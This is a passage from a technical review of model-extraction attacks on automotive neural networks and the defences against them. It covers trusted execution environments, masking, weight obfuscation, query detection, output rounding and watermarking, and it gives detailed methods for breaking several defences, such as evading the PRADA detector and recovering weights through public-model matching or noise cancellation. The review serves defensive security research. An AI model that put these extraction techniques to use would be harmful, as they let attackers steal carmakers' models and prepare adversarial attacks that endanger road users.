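Training on both libraries restored accuracy to 95.0%, so an attacker who knows which libraries might be in use can prepare for them. Other tasks running on the same chip may be a bigger obstacle than a router. Xiao and colleagues suggest running dummy networks alongside the real one to hide it, and a car that runs separate networks for signs, lanes and pedestrians may get the same effect unintentionally. The BarraCUDA team expected this to hinder attackers less on small GPUs, where a large task fills the chip and others have to wait.

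An attacker who wants the weights must also know the architecture, which they can recover first, and the exact numbers entering the network. In a car, that means controlling the camera feed or recording it after preprocessing. For 8-bit weights, they must be able to choose those numbers. This is realistic only with the car's computer on a bench, as the Berlin students had it.

None of these attacks was tested on a vehicle's computer. The closest hardware was the Jetson Orin Nano, a small relative of the Orin-X chips that XPENG uses in some cars. ModelSpy used GPUs in ordinary desktop computers, which processed between 64 and 784 images at a time and took 0.12 seconds on average. A car handles one set of camera images at a time, so each layer of a similar network would run much faster and leave less signal to analyse. A larger driving model would take longer, which would help the attacker.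 The metal of the car and the computer's housing might also weaken the emission, but none of these studies measured this.

In the scenario that Xiao and colleagues describe, someone posing as a maintenance worker walks along the corridor outside an AI company's office and records the signal through the wall. The same attack on a carmaker could expose a model that never leaves the building, such as a teacher model. However, large models often run on several GPUs, and the attacker would have to separate their signals. The team suggests using several antennas for this but has not tried it.

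## How can the model be protected inside the vehicle's computer?

A carmaker can protect a stored model with little overhead. Protecting a running model is harder and can slow it down, take up chip area or reduce accuracy, because the accelerator reads the weights many times a second, and an attacker may be able to read the same memory or measure the chip while it runs. Most protections hide the weights, which are the most useful part to an attacker, but do much less to hide the architecture.

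### Storage, start-up and internal messages

Encrypting the model file prevents someone who copies the storage chip from reading the model. It adds little overhead because the computer decrypts the file only once, at start-up. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a 1 MB model on a phone in 0.02 seconds using a common cipher. At that rate, a model with 10 billion one-byte parameters would take over three minutes to decrypt, so a car running one that large needs a dedicated decryption circuit.

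Once the model is encrypted, attackers can target the decryption key instead. Some phone apps include the key in the same package as the encrypted model, where anyone who unpacks the app can find it. In a safer design, the manufacturer burns the key into the chip and connects it only to the decryption circuit, so software can use the circuit to decrypt a file but cannot read the key. Giving every car its own key also prevents a key from one car from decrypting files copied from another. However, if the whole fleet shares one model, an attacker who extracts it from a single car still has the model used in all of them.

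Secure boot controls which software can use the key. A small program that nobody can change after production checks the maker's digital signature on the next program before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the driving software. A version counter can also stop an attacker from installing an old release with a valid signature but a known flaw.

Secure boot fails if an attacker disturbs the chip during a check, as the Berlin students did with Tesla's computer. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, describe another attack, Starbleed, which broke both the encryption and the authenticity check on the configuration files of two families of reprogrammable chips, using only the port that loads those files. They add that a valid signature does not make a model safe, because every car will accept a sabotaged model that an insider slips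 into an official release.

A maker can also withhold the model key until the car proves what software it is running, a procedure called remote attestation. The chip signs a record of the software it started, and the maker's server sends the key only if the record matches an approved version. An attacker who extracts the signing key can forge the record. This is a realistic concern because the Berlin students obtained the key that identifies each computer to Tesla's servers.

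Some reprogrammable chips erase their keys when sensors detect an unusual voltage or temperature. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker could trigger this erasure on purpose to shut a device down at a critical moment.

The messages between control units need protection too. The wiretapper in the TaskMaster study read them to copy a localisation filter, and the attacker in Chernikova and colleagues' study forged them. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that writes software standards, specifies Secure Onboard Communication to stop forgery. The sender computes a short tag from the message, a counter and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message with the wrong tag. With a 24-bit tag, a forger's guess succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. The messages stay readable, so stopping a wiretapper also requires encrypting them.

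### Running the model in a trusted execution environment

Once the computer has decrypted the model, software with root access can normally copy it from memory. A trusted execution environment prevents this. On Arm processors it is usually TrustZone, which splits the processor into a normal world for the operating system and a secure world with its own memory. Root access in the normal world does not give access to the secure world, but it may still let an attacker send images to the model and record the outputs, as Keen Lab did. A trusted environment therefore at best reduces an attacker's access from white-box to black-box.

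A whole network rarely fits, because the secure memory is small and the accelerator usually sits outside it. The secure world then has to do the arithmetic on the processor's general-purpose cores. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, put the slowdown for a whole network at up to 50 times. They take each calculation inside to be about 30 times slower than on a GPU. If a share p of the arithmetic moves inside, a run takes about

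(1 − p) + 30p

times as long as before, without counting the time to move data. Moving 1% inside adds 29% to the running time. Moving 20% inside makes a run 6.8 times as long.

Designers have tried to put only the sensitive layers in the secure world. *DarkneTZ* (2020) runs a network's first layers in the normal world and its last layers in the secure world, because the last layers are more likely to reveal the training data.

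Zhang, Gong and colleagues tested what an attacker can learn from the layers left outside. Their attacker starts from a public model with the same architecture as the target, copies the exposed weights into it, and trains it on a small number of the target's answers. The table shows the accuracy of the stolen copies for one network, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column compares each design with a network that is entirely inside, averaged over 12 combinations of network and image set.

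| Design | What stays inside | Accuracy of the copy, ResNet-18 | Average accuracy relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28× |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers, with the other layers disguised | 91.6% | 4.28× |
| Serdab | First four layers | 93.9% | 4.03× |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 87.6% | 3.92× |
| Magnitude | ReLU layers and the largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 3.91× |
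| SOTER | A random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 3.76× |
| TEESlice | Small parts trained on private data | 31.4% | 1.23× |
| Full protection | Everything | 19.9% | 1.00× |

The first five designs were little better than leaving the networks unprotected. Protecting more layers helped, but the amount needed was unpredictable. Protecting AlexNet from its last layer backwards matched full protection only once it covered 100% of the arithmetic on two image sets and 39% on two others.

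Zhang, Gong and colleagues argue that divided models leak because developers usually fine-tune a public model on private data before dividing it, by which time the private data has changed every layer. Their design, TEESlice, divides the model first. The public model stays unchanged outside the secure enclave, and the developers train only small added parts, which run inside it. TEESlice needed less than a tenth of the secure computation that the other designs needed for the same protection.

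TEESlice suits a carmaker that fine-tunes an open driving model. A carmaker that trains its own model from scratch has no public part to leave outside, but the attacker then has no public model to fill the gaps with, so the stolen copies would probably be worse than the table suggests. In both cases the architecture is poorly protected. The study assumes that the attacker can work it out from the exposed layers and the model's answers.

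Newer designs try to fit the whole network inside or extend the protection to the accelerator. Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *TEE-X*, run entire vision transformers in TrustZone on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and other machines. They replace each table of weights with the product of two narrower tables. If the original has n_in rows and n_out columns, the width h shared by the narrow tables is

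h = (n_in × n_out) / (n_in + n_out) × (T_GPU / T_TEE),

where the T's are the times for one calculation on the GPU and in the trusted environment. For a table of 384 by 384 weights and a trusted environment ten times slower than the GPU, h is about 19. The two narrow tables then hold 14,592 weights in place of 147,456, so they need about a tenth of the arithmetic, which makes up for the slower processor.

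Wilson and colleagues retrain the compressed network to imitate the original and report little loss of accuracy. When processing one image at a time, some configurations match the speed of a GPU running the original network, but the GPU would run the compressed network faster than the original.

Moving the accelerator into the secure world would avoid relying on the slow processor, but switching it between the secure and normal worlds takes time. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on a system for running language models on phones, reports that restarting the driver takes 32 milliseconds on one maker's chip. The system avoids the restart by leaving scheduling to the normal world and using a small secure driver only to launch the protected work. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes ASGARD, which extends a trusted environment to the accelerator on existing Arm chips.

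Another option is to encrypt the accelerator's external memory. *SeDA* (2025) presents an accelerator that also checks whether anyone has altered the data, and reports about 12% less overhead than earlier designs in simulations of a server chip and a small-device chip. Even with encryption, the pattern of memory accesses reveals the architecture.

Trusted environments are weaker against someone who holds the hardware. Neither Wilson's team nor Zhang and Gong's considered side channels. Oesch and colleagues point to two attacks, CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, that used the processor's own power-management controls to cause errors inside trusted environments. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) warns that putting a neural network's software inside TrustZone gives attackers more code to attack, and a flaw there could expose the car's other secrets.

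### Hiding what the chip gives off

**Masking** breaks the link between a weight and the chip's power use. The chip splits each weight into random shares and calculates with the shares separately. Suppose the weight is 77, the input is 3, and the chip counts modulo 256, so it starts again at 0 after 255. The chip could split 77 into 200 and 133, which add up to 77 modulo 256. Multiplying each share by 3 gives 88 and 143, which add up to 231, the same result as 77 × 3.

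| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| First share, chosen at random | 200 | 18 |
| Second share, the weight minus the first share | 133 | 59 |
| First share × 3 | 88 | 54 |
| Second share × 3 | 143 | 177 |
| Sum of the two products | 231 | 231 |

The sum is always 3 × 77 = 231. Each share on its own is a random number, so measuring the chip while it handles one share reveals nothing about the weight. An attacker has to combine measurements of both shares, which takes many more recordings.

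Multiplication and addition work on each share separately, but a ReLU does not. The chip can't tell from 88 or 143 alone whether the true sum is positive, so it needs extra circuits that determine this without ever joining the shares. Oesch and colleagues cite masked designs whose area-delay product, meaning chip area multiplied by running time, was 4.7 to 5.4 times that of unmasked ones. A fivefold increase could mean a chip twice as large that takes 2.5 times as long.

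**Shuffling** adds less overhead. The chip performs its calculations in a random order, so the attacker does not know which weight the chip is using at a given moment. With 16 weights in random order, the signal from any one weight at a fixed moment shrinks to a sixteenth, and the attacker needs about 16² = 256 times as many recordings. Adding up the signal over all 16 moments can reduce this to about 16 times as many. Oesch and colleagues also report that researchers have recovered the random order itself from the chip's emissions.

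**Several versions of each layer.** A carmaker cannot add masking to a finished chip, because masking needs new circuits. Shuffling assumes that the chip does one calculation after another, but accelerators do many at once. *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works on Google's existing Edge TPU by changing only the training. The method trains several versions of each layer so that any combination gives a working network, and an extra term in the loss function pushes the versions to differ. The chip then uses a random version of each layer in every run.

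The team measured the leak by recording the chip's radio emissions for one fixed image and for random images, and comparing the averages:

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r),

where μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and N the number of recordings. Values of t above 4.5 count as a leak. Switching between versions increases the variance and so reduces t.

On a two-layer digit recogniser with two versions of each layer, t fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer but only from 155 to 152 in the first, where the signal depends mostly on the image. With eight versions set much further apart, t fell below 4.5 in most of the second layer. But that test used 20,000 recordings instead of 100,000, which alone lowers t by more than half.

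The team also protected the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier, using three versions of each. The leak, measured by t, fell by 71% in the first layer and 49% in the second. Because t grows with the square root of the number of recordings, an attacker would need roughly 12 times as many recordings for the first layer and 4 times as many for the second. BarraCUDA needed at most a day of recording on a Jetson Orin Nano, so this delay would not stop a patient attacker.

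With Kurian and colleagues' defence, EfficientNet's accuracy hardly changed, but its running time rose from 19.5 to 62.0 milliseconds. The Edge TPU cannot run only the selected version, so it calculates all of them and multiplies the unwanted results by zero. Kurian and colleagues expect a smaller slowdown on chips that can run only the selected version. Their defence does not hide the architecture, which they assume the attacker already knows.

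**Dummy computation**, such as running a decoy network beside the real one, can hide the architecture. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) rate its computing overhead as high in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey of countermeasures. A decoy as large as the real network roughly doubles the computation.

**Jamming and shielding** make the emissions themselves harder to pick up. The Wi-Fi router that disturbed ModelSpy was in effect a weak jammer. A deliberate jammer would have to cover 5 to 6 GHz, the range in which the tested graphics chips leak, so it would disrupt Wi-Fi and could also interfere with the messages that some cars exchange at around 5.9 GHz. A metal enclosure adds almost no delay, but Mohammadi and colleagues class it as expensive. It would be more useful against an eavesdropper in the next car than against an owner, who can remove it.

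**Compiler changes** alter a network's trace without changing its design. A compiler translates the network into instructions for the chip, and it can order and group the same calculations in many ways. *Compilation as defense* (2025), from the security company Mindgard, describes testing up to 500 such arrangements per network against DeepSniffer, an attack that guesses the layers from memory activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, reconstruction accuracy fell from 0.17 to 0.10 for the classifier DenseNet121 and from 0.22 to 0.13 for the object detector YOLOv4. The search took about 83 hours of GPU time in total, and the resulting networks ran faster.

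This is the only countermeasure here that makes the network faster, but the evidence that it protects the network is weak. DeepSniffer already got most of the architecture wrong before the change. Mindgard also did not retrain DeepSniffer on the new arrangements, although retraining restored ModelSpy's accuracy after a change of software library.

### Disguising the network

Deng and colleagues recommended obfuscation, which means changing how a network looks to an attacker without changing its output. In the simplest version, the accelerator computes with disguised weights and a trusted environment corrects the results. For example, a layer with the filters (1, 2) and (3, −1) and the input (2, 1) should output 4 and 5. The owner swaps the filters, halves the one that now comes first and doubles the other, so the accelerator stores (1.5, −0.5) and (2, 4). It returns 2.5 and 8, and the trusted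 environment reverses the scaling and the swap to recover 4 and 5.

This disguise fails if the attacker has the public model the owner started from, because scaling changes a filter's length but not its direction. Suppose the public model contains the filter (1.1, 1.9). Its cosine similarity is 0.998 to (2, 4) but only 0.20 to (1.5, −0.5), so the attacker can match it to (2, 4). Dividing (2, 4) by the ratio of its length to the public filter's length gives (0.98, 1.96), almost exactly the secret filter. Zhang, Gong and colleagues used the public model in a similar way to recover 95% of ShadowNet's disguised weights.

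Later schemes have followed the same pattern of repair and attack. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists eight, most of which combine a few simple operations. For example, NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the original values in the trusted environment. An attack called ArrowMatch broke schemes based on reordering and scaling by comparing directions, as in the example. Its inventors then proposed ArrowCloak, which adds a mask that changes the directions as well.

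*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak masks the weights with combinations of a few shared patterns, and a standard matrix calculation finds those patterns in the disguised weights. The attacker subtracts them, matches what remains to the public model and reconstructs the secret weights without querying the model.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, use much stronger masks. If X is a layer's input and W its weights, the accelerator receives both in disguised form and calculates

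(XQ₁)(Q₁⁻¹WQ₂) = (XW)Q₂,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are secret random matrices. Q₁ cancels out, and the next layer's weights begin with Q₂⁻¹, which removes Q₂. The trusted environment only has to disguise the image at the start and recover the answer at the end. On a laptop, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected network on the GPU, and was 8 to 9 times faster than running everything inside the trusted environment. It nearly tripled the stored size of ResNet-50, from 90 to 266 MB.

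Mao and colleagues prove that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals if the owner draws the secret matrices uniformly from all invertible ones. Ordinary computer arithmetic can only approximate this. The sizes of the weight tables also stay visible, which reveals much of the architecture.

Amulet also needs fresh random masks for every image. Its inventors suggest preparing them while the device is idle, and the measured slowdown does not include this work. A camera at 30 frames per second would need 108,000 sets of masks for every hour of driving. Reusing masks would be dangerous. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack on a language-model design that generated its noise by combining values from a fixed set prepared in advance. The attacker calculated a filter that cancelled the noise, then recovered the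 secret reorderings layer by layer to expose all the weights.

Other tools disguise the architecture. Nayan and colleagues reproduced the published results of NeurObfuscator, which alters the apparent number and size of the layers, and ObfuNAS, which searches for a disguised design without special hardware. Disguising the architecture probably protects a new design from competitors better than it protects the car from adversarial examples, because the exact number of layers matters little for those attacks.

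Some owners instead lock a model so that it works only with a key in the device. Oesch and colleagues report that researchers later worked out information about the key in one such scheme, HPNN, from the locked weights and the model's outputs.

Oesch and colleagues also propose running a different model in each car, so that an adversarial example made with one stolen copy might fail on the rest of the fleet. Nobody has shown that this works for a fleet, and separately trained networks often share weaknesses. The carmaker would also have to train, test and update every version.

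### What fits between two camera frames

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces one every 1,000 / 30 = 33.3 milliseconds. If the computer must finish processing each picture before the next arrives, and a protection multiplies the network's running time by s, the network must take no more than 33.3 / s milliseconds without the protection.

| Protection | Running time multiplied by | Longest unprotected running time that fits |
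|---|---|---|
| Whole network in a trusted environment | Up to 50 | 0.7 ms |
| 20% of the arithmetic in a trusted environment | About 6.8 | 4.9 ms |
| Masking, on a chip of the same size | 4.7–5.4 | 6.2–7.1 ms |
| Amulet | 2.8–4.8 | 6.9–11.9 ms |
| Three versions of EfficientNet's first two layers | 3.2 | 10.5 ms |
| A decoy network of equal size | About 2 | 16.7 ms |

These multipliers come from different chips and networks, so they give only a rough ranking. The third and last rows assume that all of the overhead is added running time.

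In practice, less time is available. A computer that handles seven cameras in turn has 4.8 milliseconds for each, and planning reduces this further. On the Edge TPU, the protected EfficientNet would process 16 pictures a second instead of 30, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second would move 1.9 metres between pictures instead of 1 metre. Restarting a software driver for 32 milliseconds would take up almost all of the 33 milliseconds between pictures at 30 pictures a second.

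A carmaker can buy a faster chip, shrink the network or protect only part of it. Partial protection makes most sense for a fine-tuned open model, because only the private additions are worth hiding.

### What existing vehicle chips offer

The protections that vehicle chip makers document mainly cover keys and start-up. Infineon's AURIX and NXP's S32 processors, which are common in control units, contain a separate security core that stores keys and checks signatures. NVIDIA's developer guide for its Jetson computers, which are related to its car chips, describes secure boot based on keys burned into the chip, disk encryption, and OP-TEE, an open-source trusted environment for TrustZone. Wilson and colleagues built TEE-X on OP-TEE and kept the network off the GPU because using the GPU could have exposed the weights.

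Mao and colleagues note that most trusted environments that include a GPU are for data centres. Tesla's newer computer, with its reserved accelerator memory, comes closer to providing such an environment in a car. A carmaker that buys its chips can switch on whatever protections they include, but masking has to be designed into the circuit from the start.

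## Can a model's outputs be made less useful for copying, and can a copy be recognised?

Online services can make a model harder to copy by looking for suspicious queries, limiting how many each customer sends and making the answers less precise. If a copy still appears, the model's owner can test whether it derives from the original. Few of the preventive methods work inside a car, because the car's owner can record ordinary driving without sending any queries, and the steering has to stay accurate. Tests for copying can help a carmaker against a competitor, but not against someone who keeps a copy private to prepare attacks.

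### Detecting and limiting queries

PRADA, a detector by Juuti and colleagues, looks for the altered images that attackers send when they train a surrogate. For each new image from a customer, it finds the nearest earlier image with the same label and records the distance between them. For ordinary images, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. If an attacker shifts every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by a tenth of the brightness range, the altered image is about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 away from its original, so the distances cluster around 2.8. PRADA scores from 0 to 1 how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

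On a traffic-sign classifier with a threshold of 0.87, PRADA raised no false alarms for simulated ordinary customers. It caught Papernot's attack after 430 queries, just as the attacker switched from real photographs to artificial ones. But it missed one of the team's own attacks, whose larger pixel changes produced natural-looking distances between queries. With a threshold of 0.94, PRADA caught that attack after 440 queries but raised false alarms in 0.1% of the blocks of 50 ordinary queries.

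That 0.1% false-alarm rate excludes the test most like driving. The team submitted 207 sequences of 30 photographs, each taken while approaching one sign. Photographs are much more alike within a sequence than between sequences, so the distances do not follow a bell curve, and the higher threshold caused many false alarms. Even 0.1% would be too high for a car. At 30 images a second, a block of 50 lasts 1.7 seconds, so the car would get a false alarm about every 28 minutes. Juuti and colleagues suggest blocking the attacker, which they think would work well for a model that serves a single client on a device, but blocking in a moving car would stop it from reading signs.

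Attackers can also adapt by adding dummy queries that restore the bell curve. The team estimates this would take at least three to ten times as many extra queries as the attack itself, and its own simple methods of generating dummies failed. Spreading the queries over many accounts also defeats PRADA, because it examines one customer at a time. *A Study on Learning-based Model Extraction Attacks and Defense Methods*, a doctoral thesis (Xiao, 2025), describes an attack that can evade PRADA and picks its queries from a pool of existing images.

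A limit on queries slows some attacks much more than others. At 10,000 queries a day, the 3 million that Carlini's team used to recover a digit recogniser would take 300 days, but an attacker who trains a surrogate on fewer than 10,000 answers could collect them in a day. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a related idea, proof of work, which keeps answers accurate but makes all customers, including honest ones, do extra computation for each answer.

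None of this affects a passive observer such as the one in TaskMaster. A car owner who feeds chosen images into the computer does send queries, but an owner with root access may be able to switch off the detector unless it runs in a trusted execution environment.

### Blocking exact extraction

Cryptanalytic extraction calculates a network's weights from the points where its output bends. It relies on tiny changes in the output, so rounding the output should stop it. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 MIT course report, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded the outputs of small networks to multiples of 2^(1−N), where N is the number of bits. At 64 bits, which is effectively no rounding, the original attack recovered eight of nine networks. At 32 bits it recovered none, although rounding changed the output by only about one part in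 ten billion.

The students then designed an attack for rounded outputs. A rounded output looks like a staircase, and the spacing of the steps reveals the slope underneath. The attacker makes a large change to the input instead of a tiny one and counts how many steps the output crosses:

slope ≈ (steps crossed × s) / 2R,

where R is the distance moved on either side of the starting point. Suppose the true output is 0.374x and the service rounds to the nearest 0.1. Moving x by 0.01 usually changes nothing. Moving from −5 to 5 changes the rounded output from −1.9 to 1.9, or 38 steps, which gives a slope of 3.8/10 = 0.38. The error is at most s/2R, here 0.01, as long as no neuron switches on or off along the way.

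| Bits | Average change in the output | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.00000001% | 0 of 9 networks | 6 of 6 |
| 16 | 0.0005% | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | A few per cent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The report concludes that 8 bits is safe, but one of its results contradicts this. In a preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers, the adapted attack produced a copy whose outputs were off by about 11% on average at 8 bits, and it failed only at 4 bits. All the networks were tiny, with at most about 3,300 parameters. The test for success was also lenient, counting any copy with an average error below 50%.

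Another approach changes the training instead of the output. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, added a penalty to the training error that grows with the differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer:

total error = ordinary error + λ × Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights of two neurons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They reasoned that neurons with similar weights would switch on and off together, so an attacker could not measure one at a time. The method adds nothing to the running time. It changed the accuracy of their digit recognisers by less than one percentage point. The attack had recovered the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours, but it failed on the protected ones after 48 hours.

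The protection lasted about a year. In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* reported that similar neurons rarely switch together. The researchers made about 1.6 million small probes around the bends in six protected networks, and none crossed the switching points of two neurons at once until the probes became fairly large. The attack had failed instead because its software assigned two bends to the same neuron if about ten of the 784 weight ratios agreed. Because the neurons had similar weights, the software grouped all the neurons in a layer together.

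The researchers replaced that rule with one that compares all the available weights and the bias. This raised recovery of the first layer's weights, up to sign and scale, from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with errors of at most about one part in five million. They did not report recovering the remaining layers, but Kurian and Aysu had argued that protecting the first layer would protect the rest. The 48-hour test had shown only that one version of the attack failed.

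### Misleading a surrogate

Surrogate training does not need such fine detail, so a defender has to change the answers more. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding class probabilities to two or three decimal places weakened their equation-solving attack, but it still did far better than an attack that saw only labels. Rounding probabilities had no effect on their attack on regression trees, which output a number. They noted that rounding that number might reduce the model's usefulness more.

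An attacker can average out random noise by repeating a query. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai et al., 2024) therefore alters the probabilities the same way each time, keeping the most likely class unchanged and limiting the total change to each answer. It assumes that the attacker knows how the method works and can list the true probabilities that would produce the answer received. Suppose the service returns (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) when the true probabilities are either (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) or (0.8, 0.05, 0.15). The attacker's best guess is the average, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which gives the correct 0.8 but doesn't show which of the other two classes is more likely.

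The stronger version of ModelGuard tries to leave as much of this uncertainty as possible. If u is the uncertainty per probability that remains after the attacker sees the answer, then

average squared error ≥ e^(2u) / (2πe),

however clever the attacker is. Raising u by 0.35 doubles the minimum error. The team reports a much better balance between protection and usefulness than earlier methods achieved.

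If a defence alters a model's output probabilities but keeps the top class correct, an attacker can ignore the probabilities and train a copy on the labels. Labels are enough for an accurate copy, but they are less useful than unaltered probabilities for making adversarial examples that transfer to the original model. The defence should therefore hinder someone trying to sabotage the model more than a competitor trying to copy it.

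A steering model outputs a single number, so a defence has no top class to preserve while changing the rest of the output. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) analyses models of this kind. It compares defences that add the same average error for honest users and prefers the one that makes the attacker collect the most answers. Independent random noise does poorly because it averages out. Averaging 10,000 answers reduces noise with a standard deviation of 0.5° to 0.005°, and a car produces that many answers in under six minutes at 30 frames a second. The paper concludes that effective noise has to depend on the queries and on how the attacker learns from the answers. A carmaker would therefore have to guess the attacker's method, and the noise would also affect the car's own steering.

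### How much error a steering command tolerates

Rounding a steering command moves the car. If the command is wrong by an angle e at the steering wheel (in radians), the car drifts sideways over a distance d by about

drift = e × d² / (2 × 15 × 2.8).

The 15 is a typical ratio of steering-wheel angle to front-wheel angle, and 2.8 metres is a typical distance between the axles. The figures in the table are for a model whose output, from −1 to 1, covers steering-wheel angles from −100° to 100°, in a car travelling at 30 metres per second. The drift is the largest possible, which occurs when the rounding error is half a step and nothing corrects it.

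| Bits | Rounding step | Drift after 1 second | Drift after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.003° | 0.03 cm | 0.1 cm |
| 8 | 0.8° | 7 cm | 29 cm |
| 6 | 3.1° | 29 cm | 117 cm |
| 4 | 12.5° | 117 cm | 468 cm |

With 4 bits, a car with 85 cm to spare on each side could leave its lane within a second. With 6 or 8 bits, it would more likely weave, because the model corrects the drift in later frames.

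Rounding the model's outputs to 16 bits would not make the car drive worse, and it would block most of the exact attacks in the MIT students' tests. But an outsider can hardly carry out those attacks on a car. An error of a few thousandths of a degree would barely affect a surrogate trained on recorded driving, and even larger rounding errors partly cancel over many frames. To spoil the copy, the carmaker would have to round so coarsely that the car drove worse.

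Other outputs have the same problem. An object detector that reports a pedestrian half a metre from the true position could cause an accident. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists two defences, AdvFT and CIP, that alter only the answers to inputs unlike the training data. For a driving model, such inputs include burning vehicles and other rare scenes in which a correct answer matters most.

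### Where these defences fit

A carmaker can send the steering motor the exact command over an encrypted link while showing a rounded one in diagnostic tools. The dashboard needs to show only the type of sign, not the detector's confidence. An attacker with root access could still read the exact values inside the computer, as Keen Lab did with Tesla's rain score.

Query detection and limits suit services with accounts and logs. For example, a supplier might let carmakers try a sign recogniser over the internet, or a carmaker might run a large model in its data centre to label images for other companies. An attacker has to send queries to these services, and a wrong or delayed answer does not steer a car. Developer kits that let outside programmers run a model on their own images are harder to protect this way, because the programmer may control the computer that counts the queries.

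Li, Pu and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage* that nobody had yet studied how to defend object detectors against extraction, and they proposed a first method. Object detectors are the closest of these models to a car's perception system.

### Recognising a copy

An owner who suspects that a rival's model is a copy can look for a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is a set of unusual inputs and answers that the owner trains into the model. A fingerprint uses features that the model already has, such as its answers to images near the boundary between two classes.

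A watermark may not carry over to a surrogate, because the thief may never query the special inputs it depends on. A thief can also try to remove it. *Class-feature Watermark* (2025) presents a removal attack that defeated earlier watermarks, then proposes a watermark tied to the features of a whole class of images instead of individual examples. After both extraction and removal, the new watermark's success rate was still at least 70.15%. The same researchers designed the attack and the watermark, so a new removal method might do better, as the new attack on Train to Defend did.

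A watermark in a driving model would also be a hazard. To mark a steering model this way, the carmaker would have to train it to give an unusual steering command for certain images. Anyone who discovered those images could use them against every car in the fleet.

*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for copied models with mathematical limits on its error rates. The test compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from an input before giving its answer. The owner adds random noise to the protected model's embeddings. To check a suspect model, the owner runs both models on the same inputs and estimates the mutual information between their embeddings, which measures how much one model's embeddings reveal about the other's. The noise sets an upper limit on this measure, and the owner calls the suspect a copy if the estimate is above a threshold τ,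 which lies below that limit.

The test can wrongly accuse an independent model or miss a copy. For a copy whose true score is I, the chance of missing it is at most

exp(−2V(I − τ)² / C²),

where V is the number of test inputs and C is a constant that depends on the estimate. A similar limit applies to false accusations. Doubling the number of inputs squares the limit, so 10% becomes 1%.

In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, CREDIT separated copies from independent models perfectly for all four kinds of network, with an AUC of 100. AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so guessing gives 50. Four older watermarks and fingerprints scored between 41 and 80. CREDIT's noise lowered accuracy on the two photograph collections by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, while the oldest watermark in the comparison lowered one network's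 accuracy by 17.6 points.

These results may not carry over to driving. Shen and colleagues tested classifiers of photographs and molecules, and none of these studies tried an ownership test on a steering model or any other model that outputs a number. Comparing embeddings could in principle work for steering, but the noise would then disturb every command. The CREDIT definition also requires independent models to have learned from unrelated data. If two carmakers each fine-tuned the same open model, such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, their models would have similar embeddings even if neither had copied the other.

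A carmaker also needs the suspect model's embeddings, which a rival's car does not display. If the rival encrypts its weights and runs the network in protected memory, the original owner cannot see the stolen model. A court might order the rival to provide access, but a positive result has limited value if the model has already become public. Oliynyk and colleagues note that the law currently protects models as trade secrets, and that an owner cannot enforce this protection once the model has leaked.

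Someone who copies a model to prepare adversarial examples has no reason to sell it or put it in a product. The copy can stay on a private computer, so the carmaker has no suspect model to test and may not know that a copy exists. Tang and colleagues likewise note that watermarks cannot prevent private use or later attacks. If investigators seized the computer after an attack, they could use an ownership test to link the copy to a particular carmaker, but the adversarial examples would already have been used on the road.

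## Should road safety depend on keeping models secret?

Secrecy is useful as one layer of protection, but a car should stay safe even if its model leaks. A carmaker ships the model in every car, cannot replace a leaked model as easily as a stolen key, and may have built it on a base model that anyone can download. The main vehicle rules require makers to protect software and keys, but they do not appear to mention the theft of a trained model by name.

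### The case for secrecy

An attacker who does not know a model usually has to work harder and fails more often. In the 2020 steering experiment, attackers' success rate fell from 98% to 4%. In Ju and colleagues' 2026 test, a pattern painted on a car was about a tenth as effective against an unfamiliar detector.

Vehicle security engineers already count secrecy as some protection. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, makers rate how feasible each attack is. One annex describes a scoring method that gives harder attacks more points, and how much the attacker must know about the product is one of its five factors. The table shows the scores for an imaginary attack, a printed patch that makes a car miss stop signs.

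| Factor | Details strictly confidential | Details public |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed (up to a month) | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise (one expert) | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 | 0 |
| Opportunity (easy) | 1 | 1 |
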